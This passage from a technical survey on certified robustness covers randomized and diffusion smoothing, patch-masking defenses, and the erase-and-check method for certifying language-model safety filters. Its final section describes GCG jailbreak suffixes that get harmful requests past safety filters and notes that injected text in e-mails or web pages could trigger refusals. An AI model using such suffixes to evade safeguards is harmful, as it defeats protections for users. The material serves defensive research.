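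On CIFAR-10, diffusion denoised smoothing certified 63.0% of images against l2 changes of up to 0.5, or 65.5% after fine-tuning. These figures are close to DiffPure's accuracy under the attack by Kang and colleagues, although the two defenses were tested with different classifiers.

DensePure (2022) combines many-step denoising with the certified vote. It denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a small vote among the results, and the winning label counts as the copy's single vote in the main count. DiffSmooth (2023) also uses a majority vote when it classifies each copy. With two possible labels, a vote among five runs raises an 80% chance of getting the right label to 94%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%.

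Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) saw this pattern on 250 ImageNet images in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*. At the middle of three noise levels, five votes raised the share of images that DensePure both classified correctly and certified (at any radius) from 40.0% to 45.6%, but lowered its accuracy without certification from 58.0% to 55.2%. The one-step method certified 38.4%. At the lowest noise level, the one-step method did as well as DensePure with five votes. DensePure can also be very slow. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that certifying one ImageNet image took 52 minutes on a single graphics processor.

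### Purifiers that look at the image again

Adding a vote is not enough to certify some purifiers. GDMP and MimicDiffusion use the original input to guide the denoising, so the attacker's change enters the calculation again without the noise that the theorem relies on.

Adjusting the noise level to each image causes a related problem. The theorem compares the votes at two nearby images under the same σ, but if σ depends on the input, an attacker who changes the image may also be able to change σ. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that an earlier method's certificates were unsound because it chose σ separately for each test image without a proof that covered the whole procedure.

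Lyu and colleagues certify defenses that look at the image several times. Every look must add Gaussian noise, but what happens at each one may depend on the results of earlier ones. If the looks use noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on, together they count as a single look with noise σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

The usual radius formula then applies. For example, two noisy copies with σ = 0.71 count as one with σ = 0.5. Adapting does not reduce the certified radius, since averaging the same number of noisy copies without adapting would give the same σ. Like the first smoothing guarantees, the proof is based on differential privacy, but it uses a newer definition of privacy that gives exactly the radius Cohen and colleagues found.

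The two-step defense uses a first noisy look at the image to build a mask that hides irrelevant parts, so the second look includes only what remains. If an attacker may shift each pixel by a small amount, hiding three quarters of the image halves the maximum l2 size of the visible change. The defender can then halve the noise in the second look. The attacker may influence the mask, but the noise in the first look already accounts for that. The mask doesn't help against l2 attacks, because the attacker could put the whole change in the visible quarter.

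The mask helps more when more of the image is irrelevant to the task. One task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces. At σ = 0.5, the mask raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% for l-infinity changes of 0.004, about one brightness step. On ImageNet, where the main object often fills much of the picture, the gain was at most 1.6 points. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds instead of 12. For the CIFAR-10 tests, Lyu and colleagues allowed a 5% chance of a false certificate, fifty times the usual limit.

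Shpilevskiy and colleagues extended this to guided diffusion. Their purifier starts from pure noise, as MimicDiffusion does, and moves each predicted image a little towards the input. Each move uses part of a fixed budget, and once the budget runs out, the remaining steps can't use the input. At the highest noise level, the version with five votes certified 32.0% of the 250 test images, compared with 26.8% for the one-step method. At the lowest level, the one-step method was slightly ahead. These differences are small for so few images, but the proof shows that a guided purifier can have a certificate.

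There is now also a sound way to choose the noise level, σ, for each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses one smoothed model to choose σ from a short list and another to classify the image with that σ. The first model has a certificate that its choice stays the same within some radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their error probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues also wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

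The practical gain on ImageNet is limited. The fine-tuned version, which chooses σ for each image, certified 48.0% of images at a radius of 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. Diffusion denoised smoothing certified 52.4% at 1.0 and 0% at 2.0 with σ fixed at 0.5, and 37.4% and 24.0% with σ fixed at 1.0. Choosing σ for each image lets one system cover both radii, but someone who knows which radius matters does better with a fixed σ.

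### Denoising without the vote

In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) tested diffusion denoising on a general-purpose vision model that can also outline objects, estimate depth and find matching pictures. Their procedure denoises the image and passes it on without a vote, so the results come from attack tests and carry no certificate.

Heavy noise made the model worse at every task even without an attack. For the smallest version of the model, classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6% and the retrieval score from 84.5% to 62.0%. Depth errors grew most in the largest version, by 57%. Light noise did almost no harm, but one attack with l-infinity changes of three brightness steps reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%.

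In tests by Belousov and colleagues, heavy noise withstood every attack. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each attack step followed the gradient from a single random noise draw instead of an average over many. Attacks that went through heavy noise at every step failed regardless of the defense. This could be because the noise destroys the attacker's change, as the researchers conclude, or because randomness misled the attacker's search.

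### The best certified results so far

The highest ImageNet figures come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). They search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, then train the classifier on those images, leaving the diffusion model unchanged. Certified accuracy was 74% at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0, compared with 68%, 59% and 22% after training on ordinary denoised images.

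Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure could be off by about nine points. The 74% is therefore not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues got from 1,000 images. The improvement at large radii is more convincing because a different approach also produced one. Lei and colleagues trained a single network to denoise and classify in one pass. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than diffusion denoised smoothing, and up to 11.6% higher at large radii. Diffusion denoised smoothing therefore seems to be weak at large radii because its classifier and diffusion model were not trained to work together.

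*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones but has lower certified accuracy on ImageNet.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a far larger gain for l1 changes. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, certified accuracy rises from 29.2% with the earlier uniform-noise method to 81.0%. The new method computes the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the network near each image. The smoothing theorem requires a valid lower bound on the real network's votes, so these figures count as certificates only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

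Deterministic methods still trail at these radii. But Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing the chance would take many more noisy copies. More copies are not always needed, though. With 100,000 unanimous votes, lowering the error limit from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the largest certified radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

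Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, weaken the guarantee to save computation. They tune a quick test on a sample of ordinary images and use it to decide whether to trust a prediction. On average over future images, the test is guaranteed to approve an altered prediction at most 5% of the time, or whatever limit the user sets. At an l2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it approved 56.1% of images using one run of the network for the certification step, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing with 1,950 runs. Because the guarantee is an average and doesn't cover any particular image, an attacker who can choose which images to alter could concentrate on those where the test fails.

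## What does certification cost in accuracy and computation?

The noise used in smoothing makes every image harder to classify correctly, including images that nobody has attacked. Smoothing also takes more computation, because the vote requires hundreds or thousands of runs of the network, while an ordinary classifier needs one. Whether the certificate is worth this depends on how large a change it covers. For l-infinity attacks on large images, it covers only very small changes.

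### More noise gives a larger radius and fewer correct answers

Cohen and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier at each of three noise levels and ran CERTIFY on 500 test images with each one.

| Noise σ | Correct on unaltered images | Certified at l2 radius 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
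| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

With σ = 0.25, the classifier is the most accurate of the three but can't certify a radius beyond about 0.95, the maximum for 100,000 copies. Certifying a radius of 3.0 requires σ = 1.00, and that classifier labels only 44% of ordinary photographs correctly.

For a fixed vote share p_A, doubling the noise level σ doubles the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). But it also hides more of the picture, so the network recognizes fewer noisy copies and p_A falls. To certify a radius of 1.0, the correct label needs 97.7% of the vote at σ = 0.50 and only 84.1% at σ = 1.00. Fewer images meet the lower threshold (33%, against 37% at σ = 0.50), because at σ = 1.00 the noise has a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white. The extra noise helps only at larger radii, such as 2.0, which is just above the largest radius that σ = 0.50 can certify.

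Yang and colleagues describe the extreme case in which robustness is the only goal. The best choice would then be very wide noise, which makes the noisy copies of all images look alike. The smoothed classifier would give nearly the same answer for every image and be useless.

Better networks have reduced the loss of accuracy but have not removed it. Diffusion denoised smoothing still lowered its classifier's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points at σ = 1.0.

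### How much does a radius of 0.5 protect?

If an l-infinity attack shifts each of d values by ε, the l2 size of the change is ε√d. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, √d is about 388, so small shifts add up to a large l2 distance.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Largest l2 size of an l-infinity change of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
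| l-infinity change fully covered by an l2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |

On ImageNet, an attack that changes each pixel value by up to eight brightness steps can have an l2 length about 24 times a certified radius of 0.5. That radius guarantees the label only against l-infinity changes of up to a third of one brightness step, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

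This makes the certificate weak against l-infinity attacks. However, the same radius of 0.5 covers an attacker who shifts a single colour value by 127 of its 255 steps, which an l-infinity limit of eight steps would not allow.

Covering eight steps on ImageNet requires a certified radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the radius is at most 3.81σ, so the defender would have to add noise with σ of at least 3.2. That is more than three times the range from black to white, and far above the noise level that already cut accuracy to 44%.

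### Why a different kind of noise doesn't fix this

Three groups showed in 2020 that other kinds of noise mostly do not suit l-infinity changes as well as Gaussian noise suits l2 changes.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. A base classifier could add up all d values in the image and answer A if the total is below some threshold, and B otherwise. A certificate based only on vote shares must hold for every base classifier that would produce those shares, including this one.

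Now add independent noise with standard deviation σ to each value. Some of the noise is positive and some negative, so most of it cancels in the total, which varies with a standard deviation of only σ√d. The attacker brightens every value by ε. Nothing cancels, and the total rises by εd. The attack therefore moves the total by

εd / (σ√d) = ε√d / σ

standard deviations. The answer flips once this reaches a modest number that depends on the votes, so the largest ε that anyone can certify is a modest multiple of σ/√d. For ImageNet with σ = 0.5, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 194, while brightening every value by a single step adds 590. An invisible change to the picture shifts the total by three standard deviations.

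The shape of the noise hardly enters the argument, because a sum of many independent random numbers behaves much like a Gaussian whatever each number's distribution. For any symmetric, continuous noise drawn independently for each value, Kumar and colleagues prove that the certified l-infinity radius is at most

σ / (2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B)

as long as p_A is at least one half. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, this comes to about 2.3 brightness steps on ImageNet. Gaussian noise certifies about 0.76 of a step for the same votes, so a cleverer shape could at best triple the radius.

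Some noise shapes do much worse. Uniform noise works well for l1 changes, but for l-infinity changes its radius is always below 2√3·σ/d, however large the majority. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, that limit is about 0.003 of a brightness step. Kumar and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-10, for a given σ, the shape had almost no effect on the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images.

Their bound assumes independent noise. Blum and colleagues drop that assumption in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They show that a certificate can hold for every possible base classifier only if shifting the noise by any allowed attack leaves its distribution nearly unchanged. For a fixed l-infinity radius, this means at least 99% of the pixel values need noise whose variance grows in proportion to d. They conclude that the noise will eventually overwhelm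 the image as d grows, because pixel values stay within fixed limits.

### Do larger pictures tolerate more noise?

That last step is open to question, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly repeat each other. Cohen and colleagues' argument about resolution implies that a picture with twice as many pixels along each side tolerates twice the noise. This matches the √d growth that Blum and colleagues say is necessary. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues are consistent with this. At σ = 1.00, they classified 44% of ImageNet photographs correctly among 1,000 categories, and 47% of the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures among ten.

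The theorem by Yang and colleagues seems to rule out this escape, since it covers any smoothing scheme that is "useful" in their sense, but such a scheme must keep apart any two images whose distance is at least 1. In l-infinity, two photographs are that far apart if a single colour value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Yang and colleagues call the requirement very mild, but for l-infinity it looks rather demanding, since nobody needs a classifier that can tell those two photographs apart.

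The theorems show that finer resolution won't bring larger l-infinity certificates, though they don't prove that the certificates must become worthless as pictures grow. At the sizes people use today, the certified change is tiny. If noise with σ = 3.2 is added to an ImageNet picture, averaging every four-by-four block leaves a 56-by-56 picture with noise of 0.8. A network would have to label practically every such copy correctly to certify a change of eight brightness steps per pixel.

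### Using more than one vote

The limits apply to certificates that use only vote shares. Yang and colleagues note that a defender could collect more information about the base classifier, but that an earlier algorithm that did so ran 100 times more slowly. They also leave open whether a certificate could do better by considering many classes together instead of comparing only the top two.

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second vote with a different kind of noise. The standard radius is small because the classifier being certified might be a half-space. The second vote can rule that out, which can allow a larger radius.

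In the one-number example from Cohen and colleagues, the base classifier returned B only between −0.61 and 0.61, and the standard certificate at 0 covered changes only up to 0.1. Suppose the defender draws a second set of copies only from that interval, and the classifier returns B for all of them. The interval contains 46% of the original noise, and B received 46% of the original vote, so the defender knows that the classifier returns B throughout the interval and nowhere else. The defender can then certify changes of every size.

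For any two-class base classifier, a second distribution this informative exists, but finding it requires knowing the classifier's regions in advance. The practical method draws its second sample from noise of limited length, which tests whether the network makes mistakes close to the image. If it makes none there, and the main noise has a suitable shape, the certified l2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d once d is large enough. With σ = 0.5 and ImageNet's d, the formula gives 3.9, about twice the usual ceiling. The certificate is valid even if the network makes mistakes near the image, but the radius may be smaller.

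Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies and report consistently larger radii than the standard method's on ImageNet and two smaller datasets. The radius kept growing, as their theory predicts, when they used 200,000 to 800,000 copies, so more computation tends to give more protection with this method.

Other methods add the noise in a space with fewer dimensions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first removes features that vary little across natural images but that attackers can exploit. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) smooths in a lower-dimensional space and derives an l2 certificate for the full-size image. Earlier work had shown that choosing the noise separately for each input is subject to the same dimension limit.

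### Certifying is slow, predicting is much quicker

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics processor to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies, and 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures at that rate would take more than 1,500 hours. Newer hardware is faster, but each picture still requires the same number of network runs, and the networks have grown.

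PREDICT can use far fewer copies. With σ = 0.25 and an error limit of 0.001, it gave these results on ImageNet:

| Copies | Correct label | Wrong label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Using 10,000 took 15 seconds and added only four percentage points of accuracy.

PREDICT alone still keeps the 0.1% limit on answers that differ from the exact vote, but it doesn't compute the image's certified radius, so the user can't tell whether a small change to the image could have altered the label.

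The developer's earlier tests still provide a guarantee for the classifier as a whole. If CERTIFY gave 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on a representative test set, then about 49% of similar images will keep the right answer in the exact vote even if someone attacks all of them within that radius. On those images PREDICT will almost always return the right label or abstain, though an attacker can make it abstain more often.

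For many uses, then, certification is a laboratory test that a developer runs once. Hu and colleagues call the computation it requires prohibitive, which is fair for a system that must know each input's radius before it acts, such as a car's vision system. The description is less fair for a service that needs only a label and can accept an average guarantee, although 100 runs per label still take a hundred times the normal computation.

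### How far can the number of copies fall?

Voráček's rule of checking the vote at doubling intervals can greatly reduce the number of votes needed when the question is only whether an image is robust at one chosen radius. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, the label needs a true vote share above 97.7%. With the usual error limit, 512 unanimous votes are enough to certify an image, which is fewer votes by a factor of close to 200. An image fails after eight votes if they split four to four, which is fewer by a factor of over 10,000.

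Borderline images take the most computation. If the true share is 97.8%, settling the question could take several hundred thousand votes. A fixed-sample method would fail here because it has already used up its allowance for error and can't test again. Voráček's method can continue, and he proves that the number of copies it needs is within a constant factor of the best possible. It is the safest of these shortcuts because it saves computation without weakening the guarantee for any image.

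Another approach uses fewer copies but certifies a somewhat smaller radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a search procedure by Chen and colleagues in which the user sets the largest acceptable drop in radius.

Park and colleagues remove the sampling altogether at the time of use. They run the vote on the training images in advance and train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single run. Since the surrogate may be too optimistic, they measure its errors on a separate set of images and choose a safety margin m that is large enough for nearly all of them. The radius is then

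σ · Φ⁻¹(surrogate's top share − m)

With σ = 0.5, subtracting a margin of 0.02 from the surrogate's predicted share of 0.99 reduces the certified radius from 1.16 to 0.94. Certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and one run of the surrogate replaced up to 10,000 sampling runs. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images.

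However, the guarantee applies only to new images from the same source as the ones used to set the margin, which excludes images that an attacker has altered. The deployed system also returns the label from the surrogate, an ordinary network that processes the image once. If an attacker fools the surrogate, the proof does not ensure that the reported radius is correct for the altered image. The method seems sound for measuring how robust a smoothed classifier is around clean images, but replacing the vote with the surrogate during an attack removes the protection that the vote provides.

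The quick test by Zargarbashi and colleagues avoids this problem because only the original image has to resemble the calibration images, and the test's average guarantee extends to altered versions of that image. The system still needs 50 noisy copies to choose a label, so the total falls only from 2,000 runs to 51, about 39 times fewer. A more cautious version runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image. It approved 72.4% of images, slightly more than ordinary smoothing's 70.1%, but needed 829 runs on average, only 2.4 times fewer than 2,000.

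*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certification nearly ten times as fast on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the doubt about its approximation error applies to this speedup as well as to its accuracy figures.

Deterministic certificates need only one run of the network, and at small radii they are no longer far behind smoothing. At an l2 radius of about 0.14 on ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' network certified 41.2% of images, while Zargarbashi and colleagues' baseline of ordinary smoothing certified 56.1% with 2,000 runs. The networks differ, but a gap of 15 points may be acceptable in a system that has to answer immediately.

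### Is adversarial training a better bargain?

Adversarial training requires most of its computation during training, because the developer has to run an attack on the current model for each batch of images. Blum and colleagues used ten attack steps per batch in their own experiments, which makes training take roughly ten times as much computation. After that, the model needs one run per image and never abstains. Training a base classifier for smoothing takes about as much computation as ordinary training, since it only adds noise to the images, but the user then has to compute the vote for every image.

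Adversarially trained models also have higher measured robustness, especially to l-infinity changes. In comparisons published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, the best such model without extra training data kept 65.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks of 8/255. A smoothed classifier would need an l2 radius of 1.74 to cover the same attacks, and the best certified accuracy Cohen and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10 was 14% at a radius of only 1.5. For l2 changes of 0.5, the adversarially trained model kept 78.32% accuracy, while diffusion denoised smoothing certified up to 65.5%.

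These figures exaggerate the difference because they compare upper bounds with lower bounds, and smoothed classifiers often withstand attacks outside their certified radius. A fairer test would compare the accuracy of both kinds of classifier under equally strong attacks.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, as Voráček points out, but it has a better record than purifiers. Both of the adversarially trained defenses that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked kept their claimed robustness. An adversarially trained model is the better choice today for someone who needs a fast classifier and worries mainly about l-infinity attacks. Smoothing is worth the lost accuracy and added computation where the relevant changes are small in l2 and a failure would be serious enough to warrant a proof.

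Salman and colleagues combined adversarial training with randomized smoothing. Blum and colleagues used another form of adversarial training to get the best certified results of the time on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity changes of two brightness steps. The combination gives larger certificates, but the developer has to compute attacks during training, and the user still has to run the vote over noisy copies for each prediction.

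## How does erasing or masking part of an input give a certificate?

Smoothing covers only changes that are small in l2, and a sticker can make a large one. A 32 by 32 pixel square covers only 2% of an ImageNet picture, but an attacker who controls every pixel in it can change the picture by up to 55 in l2, far beyond the radii that smoothing can certify.

Masking can defend against an attacker whose changes are all in one place. If the defender covers every possible place in turn, one of the covered copies contains nothing from the attacker, and the model's output on that copy is the same as it would be without the attack. The defender can't tell which copy this is, so a proof has to show that the procedure gives the right answer without that information.

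### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) turned this idea into a certified defense for images. It assumes an attacker who can put anything inside one square, anywhere on the image, and who knows both the classifier and the defense. The defender needs an upper limit on the square's size.

A 32-by-32 patch has 37,249 possible positions on a standard 224-by-224 ImageNet picture, too many to mask one by one. Larger masks placed further apart can cover every position with far fewer masks. If masks of width p + s − 1 start every s pixels, at least one of them will completely cover any patch of width p. For the 32-pixel patch, masks 64 pixels wide need only six positions along each side, or 36 masks in total, and each mask hides about 8% of the picture.

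In the first round, the program classifies all 36 masked copies. On an unaltered picture the labels usually agree, and the program returns that label. If they disagree, the program can't just return the majority label, because a patch may affect most of the copies. Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog makes most copies come out as "cat". The copy whose mask covers the patch comes out as "dog", and another copy happens to come out as "fox".

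To settle the disagreement, the program runs a second round. It takes each minority copy, keeps its mask, and adds a second mask in each of the 36 positions in turn. The "dog" copy no longer contains the patch, so its label should stay "dog" under every second mask. The "fox" copy still contains the patch, so one of the second masks will cover it and the label should change. The program returns a minority label only if that label stays the same under every second mask. If none does, it returns the majority label.

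A picture gets a certificate if the classifier labels the unaltered version correctly under every pair of masks, which means 666 combinations for 36 masks. No patch within the size limit can then produce a wrong label, whichever way the program ends:

- If all the first-round copies agree, one of them is free of the patch and has the correct label, so the agreed label is correct.
- If a minority label survives the second round, one of the second masks covered the patch and gave the correct label. All the second-round copies agree, so the surviving label is correct.
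- If the program falls back on the majority label and that label is wrong, the copy whose mask covers the patch must have been in the minority. But that copy would have survived the second round, and the program would never have reached this step.

The proof uses no random noise, so the certificate has no probability of error. Like the smoothing theorem, the proof assumes nothing about how the classifier works internally. But checking the condition requires knowing the correct label, so a developer can certify only labelled test pictures, and then expect a similar share of new pictures to be safe.

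### How much does masking cost?

With a vision transformer as the classifier, Xiang and colleagues reached 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures and 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture. The same classifier was 84.8% accurate without the defense, so the defense lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by less than one percentage point. The loss is small because a dog is usually still recognizable with 8% of the photograph hidden, whereas the noise used in smoothing degrades the whole picture. The best earlier certified patch defense had 54.6% accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy, largely because it worked only with networks that process small pieces of the image.

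Processing a picture took about 0.67 seconds with 36 masks. Using fewer masks reduced this to 0.08 seconds, but they have to be larger, and certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

Certified accuracy falls when the attacker can use a larger patch, a wider choice of shapes or more than one patch. It was 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of the picture. On a sample of 500 pictures, it was 68.2% for a single square covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% for any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% for two separate 1% squares. If the real patch is larger than the defender assumed, the proof no longer applies.

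Xiang and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could undermine defenses supported only by tests. They didn't attack their own defense, because its proof made that unnecessary. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends their defense to images with several labels, still ranks it as the best certified patch defense for single-label classifiers.

### Erase-and-check

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply anyway. Some jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking tokens (words or pieces of words) to an ordinary harmful request, much as a patch attack adds a patch to an image. An automated attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for such strings. With only 20 added tokens, it succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

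Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defense called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, a classifier that labels a prompt harmful or safe before the language model answers it. The simplest version assumes that the attacker adds tokens only at the end of the request:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
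3. If the filter labels any of these copies harmful, label the prompt harmful. Otherwise label it safe.

Suppose that a model must not reveal a secret recipe, and that each word is one token. An attacker adds three words that fool the filter. With d = 4, the filter might give these answers:

| Tokens erased | Copy | Filter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tell me the secret recipe plum ladder seven | Safe |
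| 1 | Tell me the secret recipe plum ladder | Safe |
| 2 | Tell me the secret recipe plum | Safe |
| 3 | Tell me the secret recipe | Harmful |
| 4 | Tell me the secret | Safe |

The filter is wrong about the whole prompt, but it recognizes the original request after three erasures, so the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

If a suffix α of at most d tokens is added to the original request P, erasing as many tokens from the end as α contains leaves P. So whenever the filter flags P, erase-and-check also flags P + α.

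The proof holds even if the attacker fools the filter on every other copy. It also holds regardless of how the attacker found the suffix, or whether the suffix is gibberish or fluent English. If the filter is random and may give different answers for the same text, the chance that erase-and-check flags P + α is at least the chance that the filter flags P.

### Why one alarm is enough

PatchCleanser needs a second round of masking because the attacker might want any wrong label, so it has to determine which masked copies were classified correctly. An attacker who sends a harmful request wants only one answer from the filter, "safe". Erase-and-check can therefore treat the request as harmful if the filter labels even one copy "harmful".

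Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same copies, as smoothing would use. With d = 20 there are 21 copies, so a majority needs 11. If the attacker adds ten tokens, ten copies still contain some of them, and in the worst case the filter labels all ten safe. The other 11 contain only the request or its opening words, and the filter would have to flag every one to reach a majority. If the attacker adds an eleventh token, 11 copies contain added tokens, and the filter could label a majority safe.

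With an erase length of 20 tokens, the majority vote can certify a suffix of at most half that length, or ten tokens, while the any-copy rule certifies all 20. Even ten is a best case, because the harmful requests in the tests averaged about 16 tokens, and the six or so left after ten erasures may not look harmful. On 50 of these requests, the any-copy rule certified far more than the majority vote could have even in its best case. Other methods delete tokens at random before voting.

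The any-copy rule does not protect safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because a user has no reason to make a harmless request look harmful, which is reasonable if the user writes the whole prompt. But a prompt may also include a web page or an e-mail from someone else, who could get the user's harmless request refused by adding a line that the filter flags.

### A certified accuracy measured without any attack

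If the filter flags a harmful prompt, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag every version of it with up to d added tokens. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore the share of unattacked harmful prompts that the filter flags, and measuring it doesn't require generating attacks.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. They asked Llama 2, a general-purpose language model from Meta, whether each request was harmful, and it flagged 92%. Its answers vary from one run to the next, so they averaged over 60,000 samples. They also trained DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, as a classifier using 400 of the requests, and it flagged all of the remaining 120.

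Published figures vary. The first version of the paper by Kumar and colleagues gave 93% for Llama 2 on 500 requests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, quotes certified accuracies of 92% and 99% for the two filters, but the current version of the Kumar paper gives 100% for DistilBERT. The difference matters little, since a perfect score on 120 requests is consistent at 95% confidence with a true rate as low as 97.5%.

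When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter directly, 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. If erase-and-check is used with the same filter, the certificate guarantees that no suffix of up to d tokens can get any of those 120 requests past the defense.

The certified accuracy of erase-and-check is the same whether the maximum erase length d is 1 or 1,000. But a larger d takes more computation and gives the filter more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake, and certified accuracy measures neither. A filter that flagged every prompt as harmful would have 100% certified accuracy but be useless, because it would also flag every safe prompt.

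### From 21 checks to 4.6 million

Kumar and colleagues extended the method to attackers who can add tokens elsewhere. The program tries erasing each block of up to d tokens to cover a single block inserted anywhere, or each set of up to d tokens to cover tokens scattered through the prompt. The proof is the same, because one of the erasures always removes exactly what the attacker added.

The number of copies grows very differently in these versions. For a prompt of 40 tokens, including the attacker's:

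| What the attacker may add | Copies to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 6 tokens, scattered anywhere | About 4.6 million |

In a 40-token prompt, a block of j tokens can start at 41 − j positions. Adding these up for lengths from 1 to 20 gives 610 blocks, so there are 611 copies to check, including the whole prompt. For up to six scattered tokens, the program has to try every way of choosing up to six of the 40, and there are 3,838,380 ways of choosing exactly six. Covering up to 20 scattered tokens would take more than 600 billion copies.

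Certifying against several inserted blocks also takes a lot of computation, because the number of copies grows roughly as (nd)^k for a prompt of n tokens and k blocks of up to d tokens each. When Kumar and colleagues tried two blocks of up to six tokens on 30 safe prompts, the running time rose and accuracy fell much faster than with one block.

They know of no existing attack that scatters its tokens, and included this version to show that the method can be adapted to new threats. Existing attacks such as GCG add their tokens as a suffix or a block, which takes much less computation to cover.

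### Safe prompts and false alarms

A safe prompt passes only if the filter calls every copy safe, so even a rare error can add up. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 21 checks is

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19%

With 611 checks, it would be 99.8%. Real errors are not independent, though. The copies come from the same prompt and look much alike, so a filter that is right about one is likely to be right about the rest.

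The measured rates were far better than this calculation suggests. When Kumar and colleagues covered suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check correctly passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. DistilBERT was also up to 20 times faster. Its results on 120 safe prompts for the harder attacks, using one graphics processor, were as follows:

| Attack covered | Safe prompts passed | Time per prompt |
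|---|---|---|
| One block of up to 10 tokens | 98.3% | 0.28 s |
| One block of up to 30 tokens | 98.3% | 0.30 s |
| Up to 2 scattered tokens | 100% | 0.32 s |
| Up to 4 scattered tokens | 100% | 4.59 s |
| Up to 6 scattered tokens | 99.2% | 28.11 s |

On 120 prompts, the differences in accuracy amount to one or two prompts.

Kumar and colleagues prepared both filters for incomplete text. They told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear, or too short and incomplete. They trained DistilBERT on shortened copies of safe prompts, which probably explains why its performance dropped less. With Llama 2, they could raise the limit for an inserted block to only 12 tokens before accuracy and running time got significantly worse.

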